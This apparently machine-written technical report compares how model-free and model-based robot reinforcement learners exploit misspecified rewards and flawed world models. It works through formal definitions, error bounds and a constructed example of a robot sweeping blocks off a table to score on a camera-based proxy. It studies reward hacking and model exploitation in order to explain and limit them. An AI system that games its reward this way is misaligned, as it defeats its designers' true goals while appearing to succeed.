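# Exploitation of misspecified objectives in model-free and model-based robot reinforcement learning

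## How robots learn with and without a model of the world

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Roboticists use reinforcement learning for skills such as walking and grasping, which are hard to program by hand.

The *true objective* is what the designers want the robot to achieve, whether or not anything measures it. The *proxy reward* is the number that training maximises in its place; an engineer may write it by hand, or a learned model may produce it. A *misspecified objective* is any quantity that a learner maximises and that ranks some behaviours differently from the true objective. A robot can score well on such an objective while failing to do what its designers want. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) note in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*,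 a robotics textbook, that this risk is inherent in optimising a goal that somebody had to write down as a function.

A *model-free learner* improves its behaviour using outcomes it has experienced. A *model-based learner* also trains a model of the dynamics, or how the world responds to its actions, and uses that model to plan or to generate practice experience. Neither is simply more prone to exploit errors in what it maximises, because the two have different parts that can be wrong. Both depend on a reward and can exploit a flawed one. A model-based learner also depends on its model's predictions, so it can choose actions that succeed only in those predictions. A model-free learner has no such predictions to exploit, but it usually relies heavily on learned estimates of future reward, which also contain errors.

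### Reward, return and value

A robot arm's task of opening a kitchen drawer is usually described mathematically as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. The *state* $s_t$ at time $t$ includes everything that affects what happens next, such as the arm's joint angles and how far out the drawer is. The *action* $a_t$ is a small motion command, which the arm might receive ten times a second. The transition probabilities $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ give the chance of each possible next state, as determined by the physics of the kitchen. In practice the robot rarely has the full state, since no camera shows the friction in the drawer's runners. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2018), in their survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, call this partial observability a property of nearly all real-world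 tasks. Common remedies are to give the learner several recent observations at once or to use a network with memory.

The *reward* $r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$ is a single number at each step. Suppose a camera tracks a printed marker on the drawer's front. The software gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt when the marker has moved 20 centimetres, and it gives 0 at every other step. This reward is a proxy for what the designers want, which is an open drawer with its contents upright and its runners intact. The marker's position doesn't show whether the contents are upright or the runners are intact.

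A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does, often as a probability for each possible action. Training looks for a policy with a high expected *return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. If the drawer will open 50 steps from now, a discount factor of 0.99 makes that success worth about 0.61 now, while a factor of 0.9 makes it worth about 0.005. The *effective horizon*, $1/(1-\gamma)$, summarizes how many steps ahead rewards still matter, which is 100 steps in the first case and 10 in the second. At ten commands a second, the shorter horizon lasts about one second, so opening a drawer that takes five seconds counts for almost nothing.

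The *value* $V^\pi(s)$ of a state is the return the robot can expect from there if it follows policy $\pi$. A gripper that has closed on the handle earns no reward yet, but the state has a high value because the drawer will probably open soon. The action value $Q^\pi(s, a)$ is the same quantity for taking a particular action first and following the policy afterwards. Values obey a consistency rule, the Bellman equation, which ties each state to the next:

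$$V^\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[ r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) \right]$$

Software or sensors compute the reward, but the learner must estimate the value. Most algorithms do this by using the Bellman equation to update one estimate from another.

### A training cycle without a model

Many model-free learners are *actor-critic* methods. The actor is a network that represents the policy, and the critic is a second network that estimates values. In the basic version that Gammelli and colleagues describe, the arm first runs its current policy from start to finish. Early in training, it mostly misses the handle. The software records each state, action, reward and next state.

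For each recorded step the algorithm then computes a target, $y_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$, which combines the reward the robot really received with the critic's estimate for the state it really reached. The critic's estimate for the earlier state moves towards this target. The gap between the two, $A_t = y_t - V(s_t)$, estimates the *advantage* of the action: how much better things turned out than the critic expected from that state. The actor's parameters $\theta$ then change in proportion to it,

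$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha A_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. An action with a positive advantage becomes more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely. The arm goes back to the drawer with the altered policy, and the cycle starts again.

In an example with invented numbers, the gripper holds a drawer handle, and the critic's estimate of this state's value is 0.50. The arm pulls, the drawer slides three centimetres, and the reward is 0. The critic's estimate for the new state is 0.60. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is 0.594 and the advantage is 0.094, so pulling becomes more likely although no reward has yet arrived. Because this change comes entirely from the critic's estimates, the policy would also shift towards pulling if the 0.60 were far too high, and that shift would be a mistake.

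An older algorithm, REINFORCE, works without a critic and weights each action by the rewards that followed it in that attempt. This moves the policy in the right direction on average, but returns vary so much between attempts that learning is noisy and slow. A critic reduces the noise but introduces bias, since its targets rest partly on its own estimates. Another model-free method, Q-learning, has no separate actor. It learns action values directly and takes the highest-valued action, and its targets use the highest estimated value among the next actions. It can also learn from data that an older policy or a human operator produced, which matters when every attempt takes time and wears out hardware. Even so, Gammelli and colleagues say the main limitation of model-free methods is the large number of interactions they need, which is a particular burden in robotics.

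Moerland and colleagues describe the difference between model-free and model-based learning in terms of access to the dynamics. A model-free arm acting in the real world must continue from whatever state its last action produced, so to find out what a sideways tug would have done, it has to return to the handle and tug. With a model, a computer can restart from the same state any number of times.

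### Two training cycles with a model

The learned model is often called a *world model*. In their survey *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe it as an internal predictive model of how an environment evolves and how an agent's actions affect it. The term now covers systems ranging from small physics predictors to large video generators. In reinforcement learning, it more narrowly means a learned transition function together with a reward predictor.

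Training a world model resembles ordinary curve fitting. The algorithm adjusts the model until its predicted next states are close to the real ones in recorded transitions, for example by minimising the squared difference. When the observations are camera images, an encoder usually compresses each image into a short list of numbers, a *latent state*, and the model predicts the next latent state. Because this training rewards overall accuracy, the model may still be inaccurate where the task requires accuracy, however much data is available. A model could reproduce the kitchen wall perfectly and still predict the handle poorly, because the handle fills only a few pixels.

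A robot can use such a model while it acts, by planning. The cycle, following Gammelli and colleagues, runs like this:

1. The robot runs some starting policy and records what happens.
2. The algorithm fits a dynamics model to the record or, better, a set of $K$ different models that are all plausible given the data.
3. From the robot's current state, the planner runs many candidate action sequences through every model and averages the rewards that the models lead it to expect:

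$$\hat{V}(a_1, \dots, a_T) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(\hat{s}_t^{(k)}, a_t)$$

4. The robot executes only the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again.

Here $\hat{s}_t^{(k)}$ is the state that model $k$ predicts for step $t$. Replanning at each step keeps small errors from accumulating during a real attempt. If the drawer moved half a centimetre less than predicted, the next plan starts from where the drawer actually is. But replanning doesn't correct the model. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that pressing on the drawer's top edge makes it slide out. The planner selects the press, the drawer stays shut, and the planner may well keep selecting the press until the algorithm retrains the model on the failures. Gammelli and colleagues warn that optimisers naturally find errors of this kind, where predicted performance is high but real performance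 is not. Choosing behaviour because of such an error is called *model exploitation*. The set of $K$ models offers some protection, because the models tend to disagree where data is scarce. Their disagreement is a common measure of *epistemic uncertainty*, the uncertainty that more data would remove.

The other main use of a world model is to train a policy on *imagined rollouts*, which are sequences of states or images that the model produces and the real robot never goes through. Dreamer, a family of algorithms that Danijar Hafner and colleagues developed, learns this way. The robot first collects real experience, and the algorithm fits the world model, including its reward predictor, to that experience. Starting from recorded states, the policy then picks actions and the model predicts what follows. After a limited number of steps, a critic estimates the value of what would come next. The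 algorithm uses the predicted rewards and the critic's estimates to update the policy. The robot then tries the new policy on the real drawer and gathers fresh data, and the cycle repeats. One real attempt can supply the starting points for many imagined ones, which is the main attraction when a robot is slow or fragile.

Dreamer's model is a neural network, so unlike a real kitchen, it is differentiable. As Moerland and colleagues explain, this lets the algorithm calculate directly how a small change in the policy would alter the predicted return. Dreamer then adjusts the policy to raise the predicted return, whether or not the prediction is accurate. Most models learn to predict only a single step. In longer rollouts they run on their own output, and their errors accumulate until the predicted sequence may have little to do with the real dynamics.

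A planner uses the model to choose each action, so correcting the model changes the planner's behaviour immediately. A policy trained on the model's predictions does not use the model when it acts, so any errors it learned from the model remain until further training removes them.

### Dyna, and a division of degree

Richard Sutton's Dyna, from the early 1990s, learns from both real and synthetic experience. After each real step, the variant called Dyna-Q uses the observed transition to update its action values with Q-learning and to update its model. Then, $n$ times, it draws a state-action pair from past experience, uses the model to predict the next state and reward, and applies the Q-learning update to this synthetic transition.

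With $n = 0$ this is plain Q-learning. Moerland and colleagues report that Dyna makes up to a hundred such model steps for every real one. At that setting, about 99 per cent of its value updates rest on the model, though the update rule is the same as in Q-learning. Dyna still limits how far a prediction can stray from the data, because it starts from places the robot has visited and predicts only one step.

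Moerland and colleagues describe a range from model-free learning, which involves no planning effort, to exhaustive search. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, is well towards the search end, making about 320,000 calls to its model before each real move by their count. Its programmers gave it the exact rules of Go, so its search could not encounter errors in the dynamics, whereas a robot searching as hard through a learned model could.

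Some model-free methods also resemble model-based ones. Q-learning methods often keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past transitions that they reuse many times. Moerland and colleagues point out that this store is itself a kind of transition model, and they call the line between the two thin. One difference still matters for exploitation. A buffer can go out of date, but it returns only transitions that occurred, whereas a trained model also predicts transitions that never did. A policy that learns by trial and error in a physics simulator counts as model-free because engineers wrote the simulator and no algorithm learned it from the robot's data. The policy can still exploit the simulator's errors, much as it could exploit those of a learned model.

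Definitions of "model-based reinforcement learning" vary too. Moerland and colleagues reserve the term for methods that also learn a policy or value function covering all states, which excludes a robot that only plans over a learned model. This report uses "model-based" for both because the wider definition is more practical for studying exploitation. A robot that only plans can be misled by its model as readily as Dreamer can.

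### Two meanings of "goal-directed"

Psychologists use "goal-directed" in a sense that can cause confusion here. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, give two criteria for it. The behaviour must reflect knowledge of what the action leads to, and the subject must want that outcome at the moment of choice. A habit is an action that past reward has reinforced, whatever the outcome is worth now. In the classic test, called devaluation, experimenters train an animal to press a lever for food, make the food unpalatable, and then measure how often the animal presses when no food comes. The animal presses less if its behaviour is goal-directed, but carries on if it has formed a habit, typically after long training. Dolan and Dayan describe the same pattern in people, with a briefly trained group adjusting after devaluation and an extensively trained group failing to adjust.

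Neuroscientists have linked goal-directed choice with model-based learning and habit with model-free learning. *How Sequential Interactive Processing Within Frontostriatal Loops Supports a Continuum* bases this link on flexibility, since a system that simulates outcomes can adjust as soon as its goals change. A model-free system retrieves what *Motivational control of habits* calls cached action values. When circumstances change, it has to revise them bit by bit across the entire value function, which *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* singles out as a source of error. Researchers dispute whether habit is the same as model-free learning. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) points to more recent accounts that trace habits to repetition alone, and Dolan and Dayan had already treated the two kinds of control as ends of a likely spectrum.

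In robotics, "goal-directed" simply means that the robot's training aims at a stated goal. Gammelli and colleagues write that a reward signal "defines the goal of the agent" in both model-free and model-based learning. Designers can also give a model-free policy the goal as an extra input, such as an instruction naming one of several drawers, and reward the robot when that drawer opens. Such a robot is goal-directed in the roboticist's sense but may still fail the psychologist's test. If its designers began to penalise opening the drawer, it would keep pulling until enough penalties had lowered the value it had learned for doing so, while a planner given the new reward function could stop at its next replanning step. This report uses the robotics sense from here on.

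### Learning after deployment

*Continual learning* means learning while the tasks, the surroundings or the robot's body change. Zuffer, Burke and Harandi (2025), in *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, add that the learner should keep its earlier skills as it gains new ones, which neural networks do not do by default. They observe that current deep reinforcement learning works best in fixed environments that an agent can search exhaustively by trial and error.

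A laboratory can keep a drawer, an arm and the lighting constant for months. Zuffer and colleagues list changing environments, wear and tear that alters a robot's mass or dynamics, and shifting user preferences as reasons for a robot to keep learning outside the laboratory. In the kitchen, damp may swell the drawer's wooden runners and the gripper's pads may wear smooth. Both change the dynamics, so the world model begins to predict wrongly and the critic's values reflect a success rate the arm no longer achieves. The owner may also start keeping glasses in the drawer and want it opened slowly. The dynamics then stay the same but the true objective changes, so a reward that was adequate before is now misspecified.

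New data does not correct this immediately. In an illustration by Moerland and colleagues, a small neural network learned from 150 data points under one set of dynamics, then received 50 more after the dynamics changed. It adapted poorly because it was still being fitted to the old points as well as the new ones.

### What can be wrong in each learner

The table shows where error can enter each kind of learner. A planner has a value estimate only if its designers add one to score the state at the end of each plan, as many do so that the planner doesn't have to search further ahead.

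| Learner | Reward | Value estimates | Learned dynamics model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free actor-critic | Can be wrong | Can be wrong | None |
| Planner that replans at each step | Can be wrong | Can be wrong, where the planner uses them | Can be wrong |
| Policy trained on imagined rollouts | Can be wrong, as can the model's prediction of it | Can be wrong | Can be wrong |
| Dyna-Q | Can be wrong, as can the model's prediction of it | Can be wrong | Can be wrong |

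## How errors in reward and in dynamics reverse the ranking of behaviours

An objective can be inaccurate without doing harm. If a robot's proxy reward were half the reward its designers intended, the ranking of policies would not change. Exploitation requires a reversal, in which one policy scores higher than another on the quantity the learner maximises but lower on the true objective. Theorists have given matching definitions of the reversals caused by a wrong reward and by a wrong dynamics model.

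### Hackable rewards and exploitable models

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions in one fixed environment. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward function $R_1$, and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under $R_2$. The two reward functions are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

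$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

If no such pair exists, the reward functions are *unhackable*. Ties do not count as reversals, so a proxy can score two behaviours equally when the true objective does not, and still be unhackable. The definition treats the true objective as a reward function too. This is a simplification, because a designer may be unable to write down everything that matters as a number per step.

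Their example is a household robot that can clean any combination of attic, bedroom and kitchen. Suppose each room is truly worth 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse combination above a better one. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (truly worth 1) above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (truly worth 2). Wrong weights can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy of 1 per room causes no reversal. If the kitchen is truly worth 3 instead, the same proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together (truly worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone. Roughly, a designer can leave out details if together they matter no more than any single detail the reward includes.

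Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, keep the reward fixed and vary the dynamics instead. Let $T$ be the true transition probabilities and $T'$ those of a learned model. The two are *exploitable*, relative to a set of policies and a task, if the set contains $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi).$$

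Suppose a gripper has to hold a cup and the reward is 1 for every step the cup stays up. The grip on the handle never fails, so with a discount factor of 0.99 it is worth 100. The grip on the rim has a 1 per cent chance of slipping at each step, which makes it worth about 50. Now suppose the learned model swaps the two slip probabilities. None of its probabilities is off by more than one percentage point, but a planner that uses it will choose the rim and lose about half the return.

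Both definitions cover whether a reversal exists somewhere in the set of policies, but not whether training would find it. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They also note that their definition is symmetric, so it counts behaviours with a high true return and a low proxy return, which a learner is unlikely to find.

### Why reversals are almost always possible

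The cleaning robot's attic-and-bedroom proxy was safe because the robot had only eight policies, one for each combination of rooms. If the robot can also act randomly, the proxy is no longer safe. A policy that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else earns 0.5 on the proxy, while one that always cleans the kitchen earns nothing on the proxy but twice as much true reward as the attic policy.

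Joar Skalse's summary of the work, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, gives a short argument for why this happens in general. Suppose two reward functions, $R_1$ and $R_2$, never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, and neither gives every policy the same return. Then some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Suppose the robot tosses a weighted coin once, at the start, and follows the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst one otherwise. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, the return of this mixture rises steadily from the minimum to the maximum under each reward function. Any other policy $\pi$ therefore has the same return as some mixture under $R_1$ and some mixture under $R_2$. If $\pi$ matches the 0.3 mixture under $R_1$ and the 0.7 mixture under $R_2$, then the 0.5 mixture beats $\pi$ under $R_1$ and loses to it under $R_2$, which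 is a reversal. To avoid reversals, every policy has to match the same mixture under both reward functions, which makes the two rankings identical. Bhamidipaty and colleagues observe that the same argument works for two transition models, because the return of a coin-toss mixture also rises steadily under each model.

However, most robot policies choose each action from the current observation alone, without remembering a coin toss, and the proof is harder for such policies. Skalse and colleagues proved the result for rewards by using the fact that a return is a weighted sum of rewards, where the weight on each reward is proportional to how often the policy visits that state and takes that action. Their proof does not carry over to models, because changing the dynamics changes these *visit counts*, whereas changing the reward does not.

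The proof by Bhamidipaty and colleagues covers both cases by looking at how returns change when the policy changes a little. With finitely many states and actions, the return is a ratio of polynomials in the policy's action probabilities, so it varies smoothly and has a gradient almost everywhere a learner would look. Now compare the gradients of two returns, $J_1$ and $J_2$, at some policy $\pi$. Unless they point in exactly the same direction, there is a direction $v$ in which one return rises and the other falls:

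$$\nabla_v J_1(\pi) > 0 > \nabla_v J_2(\pi).$$

A small step along $v$ and a small step against it give two policies that $J_1$ and $J_2$ rank in opposite orders. Such a pair exists unless the gradients point the same way at every policy. If they do, moving between policies with equal $J_1$ never changes $J_2$, so $J_2$ is an increasing function of $J_1$ and the two rankings are identical.

The resulting theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an *open subset*, meaning at least one policy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. On such a set, two non-trivial transition models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically. The same holds for two reward functions, which recovers Skalse and colleagues' result as a special case. Excluding policies that no sensible algorithm would produce may not avoid the problem, because the set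 of all policies within some margin of the best still contains an open subset, and so does the set of all nearly deterministic policies.

A learned model of a real robot will almost never rank every policy correctly, so by this standard practically every world model is exploitable. However, the two policies in the proof are arbitrarily close together, and their returns may be almost identical. The theorem rules out a perfect guarantee, but it does not show how large the reversals are or how easily an optimiser reaches them.

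### From exploitation to hacking, but not back

Bhamidipaty and colleagues also show that any exploitable pair of transition models can be turned into a hackable pair of reward functions. If a learned model wrongly ranks $\pi'$ above $\pi$, we can build a new reward that is positive for the states and actions $\pi'$ visits more often than $\pi$ under the true dynamics, and negative for those it visits less often. The new reward ranks $\pi'$ above $\pi$ and the original ranks $\pi$ above $\pi'$, so the two rewards are hackable. For the cup, the new reward would be positive for using the rim grip. A planner with a wrong model can behave as if it were optimising such a reward.

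Not every reward error can be converted into a dynamics error. If the true reward depends only on which of two buttons the robot presses, and the proxy rewards the wrong one, the pair is hackable. Yet no error in the dynamics could cause the same mistake, because what happens after a press does not affect the return. Similarly, a robot with a discount factor of 0 considers only the immediate reward, so a wrong reward can mislead it but wrong predictions about later states cannot. Reward errors can therefore cause every reversal that dynamics errors can, and some others.

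The two theories differ again when the robot chooses from a finite list of policies, such as a dozen stored controllers. For rewards, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is always an unhackable, non-trivial proxy that doesn't copy the true ranking exactly. The proof gradually turns the true reward into its opposite. Two policies must tie before they swap places, so the proxy at the first tie has lost a distinction without reversing anything. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that this needs one more condition, which is that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a single line. If they do, every pair ties at the same moment and the proxy becomes trivial. In a summary, Skalse plays down the result's practical value, since the proxy may be little more than a slight perturbation of the true reward.

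For transition models, there is no guarantee that a finite set of policies allows a model that ranks them imperfectly but still cannot be exploited. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe a task with two states and three policies, in which one policy earns the full reward in both states, one earns it in only one state and one never earns it. Every possible model ranks these policies in that order, so no model can get the ranking wrong or be exploited. The example therefore shows only that the guarantee does not hold in general, which is narrower than their claim that exploitation persists on finite sets. They leave open which tasks would restore the guarantee.

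### How the damage grows with the horizon

How much a reversal costs depends on how far an error can shift a policy's value. Suppose the proxy reward is off by at most $e$ at each step. Added up over the future, the errors come to at most

$$e + \gamma e + \gamma^2 e + \dots = \frac{e}{1-\gamma}.$$

Doubling the effective horizon doubles this limit. It also doubles the return on offer, so the error stays the same in proportion.

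An error in the dynamics carries forward. If an imagined rollout still has the cup in the gripper when the real cup has fallen, every later reward in the rollout is wrong too, even with a perfect reward function. The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, bounds the resulting gap between a policy's predicted value and its real value. Let $\delta$ be the *total variation* error of the model, which is the largest amount by which it misjudges the probability of any event at the next step. For rewards between 0 and 1, the lemma as Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it comes to

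$$|V - \hat{V}| \le \frac{e}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma \delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The effective horizon $h$ is squared because the model can assign a share $\delta$ of the probability to the wrong next states at each of about $h$ steps, and each mistake can affect up to $h$ steps of later reward.

Lobel and Parr point out that this overcounts. The usual proof lets the model misplace a fresh share of probability at every step, and over a long horizon the shares add up to more than the whole. They instead track how much of the predicted distribution still overlaps with the real one. At least $1-\delta$ of the overlap survives each step, so after $t$ steps at least $(1-\delta)^t$ remains. This leads to a bound that levels off at the largest possible return:

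$$|V - \hat{V}| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-e}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}.$$

The table applies the formulas to an error of 0.01, placed either in the reward or in the dynamics.

| Effective horizon | Largest possible return | Reward error | Dynamics error, original lemma | Dynamics error, Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 100 steps | 100 | 1 | 99 | 49.7 |
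| 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 10 | 9,990 | 909 |

At a horizon of 1,000 steps, the original lemma allows an error ten times larger than any return the robot could earn. Lobel and Parr's bound cannot be improved, because a two-state problem much like the cup example reaches it exactly. If the real grip never slips but the model predicts a 1 per cent chance of slipping, the predicted slips act like a heavier discount on future reward, and at a horizon of 100 the model undervalues the grip by 49.7, the most the bound allows.

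A planner's loss can be twice the bound, because the model may overestimate the value of the policy the planner selects by the full bound and underestimate the value of the best policy by the same amount.

Reward errors are not the milder problem, despite these figures, because nothing keeps $e$ near 0.01. A reward that ignores broken glasses can be wrong by its entire range whenever a glass breaks. The effect of dynamics errors also grows with the square of the number of steps only if reward is at stake at every step. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a version for a fixed number of steps in which each dynamics error counts in proportion to the range of values still to come. If a robot earns a single reward of 1 for opening a drawer, that range stays at 1. Over 50 steps, a dynamics error of 0.01 can then shift the value by about 0.5, compared with about 12 if every step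 carried its own reward of up to 1. An error of half the drawer's value is still serious, but the error grows in proportion to the number of steps.

### The safe horizon

Since tiny reversals hardly matter, Bhamidipaty and colleagues relax their definition. A true and a learned transition model are $\varepsilon$-*exploitable* if some pair of policies has opposite rankings and both gaps exceed $\varepsilon$. For that to happen, the model's errors on the two policies must add up to more than $2\varepsilon$, so at least one error must exceed $\varepsilon$. If Lobel and Parr's bound is no larger than $\varepsilon$, such a reversal is impossible. The horizon at which the bound equals $\varepsilon$ is the *safe horizon*, which works out as

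$$H = \frac{1+\varepsilon}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta} + \left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2}\right)^2}.$$

Any effective horizon up to $H$ is safe, whatever the set of policies. With a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 1$, equivalent to one step of holding the cup, $H = 1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. A total variation error of $\delta = 0.01$ gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 gives 101. At ten commands a second, a model that is a hundred times more accurate therefore extends safe planning from about one second to about ten.

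A simpler rule, slightly stricter than necessary, is that the model is safe if

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} < \sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}.$$

For the same two errors, the rule allows horizons of just under 10 and 100 steps. Conversely, it limits reversals to $100\delta$ at a discount factor of 0.9 and to $10{,}000\delta$ at 0.99.

These results are hard to apply to a robot. The theorems assume finitely many states and actions, whereas joint angles and camera images vary continuously. Zhu and colleagues' bounds allow continuous states, but they also measure error by total variation, which is a harsh standard for physical predictions. If a model predicts one exact gripper position and the gripper ends up a millimetre away, the total variation error is 1, the largest possible, because the two outcomes do not overlap. With a tolerance of 1, the safe horizon then shrinks to two steps. The formula also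 uses the model's worst error over all states and actions, so one badly modelled region has the same effect even if the robot never visits it. Finally, $\delta$ has to be estimated, because nobody knows the true dynamics of a kitchen.

Even in small problems, the bound can far exceed the actual damage. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared four learned models with the true dynamics of a three-state problem, where the largest return was 10. A model with an error of 0.14 caused no reversals among the policies they examined, although the bound allowed reversals of up to 5.58. The largest reversal was 4.35 for a model with an error of 0.64, but only 0.66 for a less accurate model with an error of 0.81. The size of a model's error is a poor guide to the damage unless one also knows which policies the error affects.

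### When a wrong model still ranks correctly

Zhu and colleagues make the same point with two extreme constructions. In one, an arbitrarily small dynamics error reverses the ranking of two nearly tied actions. In the other, the model has a total variation error of 1 but still gives every policy exactly the right value. For example, a model may always predict the wrong colour for the kitchen wall, but this error is harmless if the colour affects neither the reward nor anything that happens later.

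Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, explain why large errors often do less harm than the bounds allow. Subtract the model's errors on two policies and you get the error in their comparison:

$$\left[J(\pi) - J(\mu)\right] - \left[\hat{J}(\pi) - \hat{J}(\mu)\right] = \left[J(\pi) - \hat{J}(\pi)\right] - \left[J(\mu) - \hat{J}(\mu)\right].$$

Here $\hat{J}$ is the return the model predicts for a policy. If the model underestimates the returns of both policies by 30, the errors cancel when the policies are compared, and the predicted difference is exact. Simulation bounds ignore this cancellation because they treat the two errors as if they always had opposite signs.

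They tested this on two simulated control tasks, a running cheetah and a walking figure. For each task they trained 45 policies with three model-free algorithms, then fitted a set of five dynamics models to 500,000 recorded transitions. They ranked the policies by their returns in imagined rollouts of 500 steps and compared this ranking with the one from the simulator. Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.962 for the cheetah and 0.800 for the walker. The two rankings therefore disagreed on roughly one pair of policies in fifty for the cheetah and one in ten for the walker.

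Those policies had learned without the model, so their training had not pushed them towards its errors. Choosing among more candidates favours those errors somewhat, because the top score is more likely to belong to a policy whose return the model overestimates. When the number of candidates rose from 8 to 32, the loss from picking the top-scoring policy nearly doubled on the walker but shrank on the cheetah. Training some of the policies further inside the frozen model lowered their real returns on both tasks. The evidence is thin, with only two tasks, but it fits the theory that a model can rank existing policies well and still give poor results when policies are optimised against it.

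### Both errors in one robot

A constructed example combines the two kinds of error. Twenty blocks lie on a table, and the designers want them in a box beside it. The true return is the number of blocks in the box after a minute. No sensor looks into the box, so the proxy reward counts the blocks that have left the camera's view of the table. The robot can do one of three things:

- Behaviour A places blocks in the box one at a time and manages ten.
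- Behaviour B sweeps fourteen blocks off the edge of the table, and two of them happen to land in the box.
- Behaviour C tries to scoop up all twenty blocks at once. In reality the gripper jams and no block moves, but the learned model predicts that all twenty leave the table.

| Behaviour | True return | Proxy return in reality | Proxy return in the learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
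| B | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The true and proxy rewards are hackable because of behaviours A and B. The real and learned dynamics are exploitable because of behaviour C, which ranks first under the learned dynamics and last under the real ones.

A model-free learner has no prediction about C to mislead it. It tries C and earns 0, tries A and earns 10, then tries B, earns 14 and settles there. If it never tried B, it would stay with A, the behaviour the designers wanted, but only because it had explored too little.

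A model-based learner compares the predicted returns and picks C. The gripper jams, the proxy reward is 0, and the algorithm retrains the model on the failure. The model now predicts 0 for C, so the planner picks B, and the robot receives the predicted proxy return of 14. Further sweeping gives the algorithm nothing to correct, because the model's prediction is right and the camera counts what its programmers specified. Both learners end up with a true return of 2, and a more accurate model would only have led the robot to B sooner.

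Experience exposed the model's error because the model had predicted something the camera records. The reward's error concerns the inside of the box, which the camera does not record. To find this error, the designers need information from outside the training loop, such as from a person who looks in the box or a scale underneath it.

### When experience corrects the model

The robot corrected its model after one failure mainly because it tried the behaviour that the model had wrong. Planners tend to do this when the model is too optimistic, since an overrated behaviour ranks higher. A pessimistic error can last indefinitely, because the planner may never try the underrated behaviour. If the model had predicted 5 for B, the planner would have settled on A after C failed and never collected the data that would raise B to 14. That error would have helped here, because B exploits the reward,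 but with a sound reward it would hide a better behaviour. Some algorithms, such as R-Max, direct the learner towards whatever is still uncertain in the model, which helps to uncover pessimistic errors but means trying things that may fail.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues trace the early worry about exploitation to the fact that model-free learners correct their errors by trial and error, while a policy trained entirely on a fixed dataset, practising only in a learned model, has no such way to correct its errors.

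The robot must also be able to survive the failure and detect it with its sensors, and retraining must change the prediction. If the network is still being fitted to thousands of older transitions, as in Moerland and colleagues' illustration, one jammed gripper may barely change what it predicts.

A recorded failure may not show whether a robot's planner or its model needs fixing. Zhu and colleagues divide the robot's lost return into the part it would lose even with perfect predictions, because its planner is limited, and the part that the model's errors add or happen to remove. They construct a family of two-step worlds in which this division differs but the robot's record of past attempts is identical, so no analysis of the record can tell a planner's fault from a model's fault better than a coin toss. The worlds differ only in actions the robot has not tried, so the model may be exactly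 right about everything the robot has done. Deliberately testing the untried actions can supply the missing information.

Chance makes all of this slower. C failed completely, so one attempt was enough, but the results of real attempts vary, and two behaviours may differ only slightly on average. Zhu and colleagues show that the number of trials needed to tell which is better grows with the inverse square of the difference, so halving the difference quadruples the trials. Ariq and Ahmad ran into this problem when they used real outcomes to check their model's rankings. With 64 real episodes per choice, their method certified the best policy in 13.2 per cent of the cheetah cases and in none of the walker cases, partly because its error margins were very conservative.

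The robot with the blocks also had only three behaviours, so the model had few predictions to get wrong. An arm that plans over continuous motions has endless variations on C, such as scooping slightly lower or faster. One failure rules out all these variations only if the retrained model generalises from the jam to similar scoops. Otherwise the planner chooses the next overrated variation and fails again.

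## How model-free robots exploit a wrong reward

A model-free robot learns what its reward favours by trying behaviours, which software then scores. Training makes a behaviour more frequent if it scores better than the robot's usual attempts, whether the score comes from doing the task or from an error in the reward. This is how the robot with the twenty blocks learned to sweep them off the table. Errors in the critic's value estimates can add to the problem, but this failure would happen even with a perfect critic.

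### Early cases

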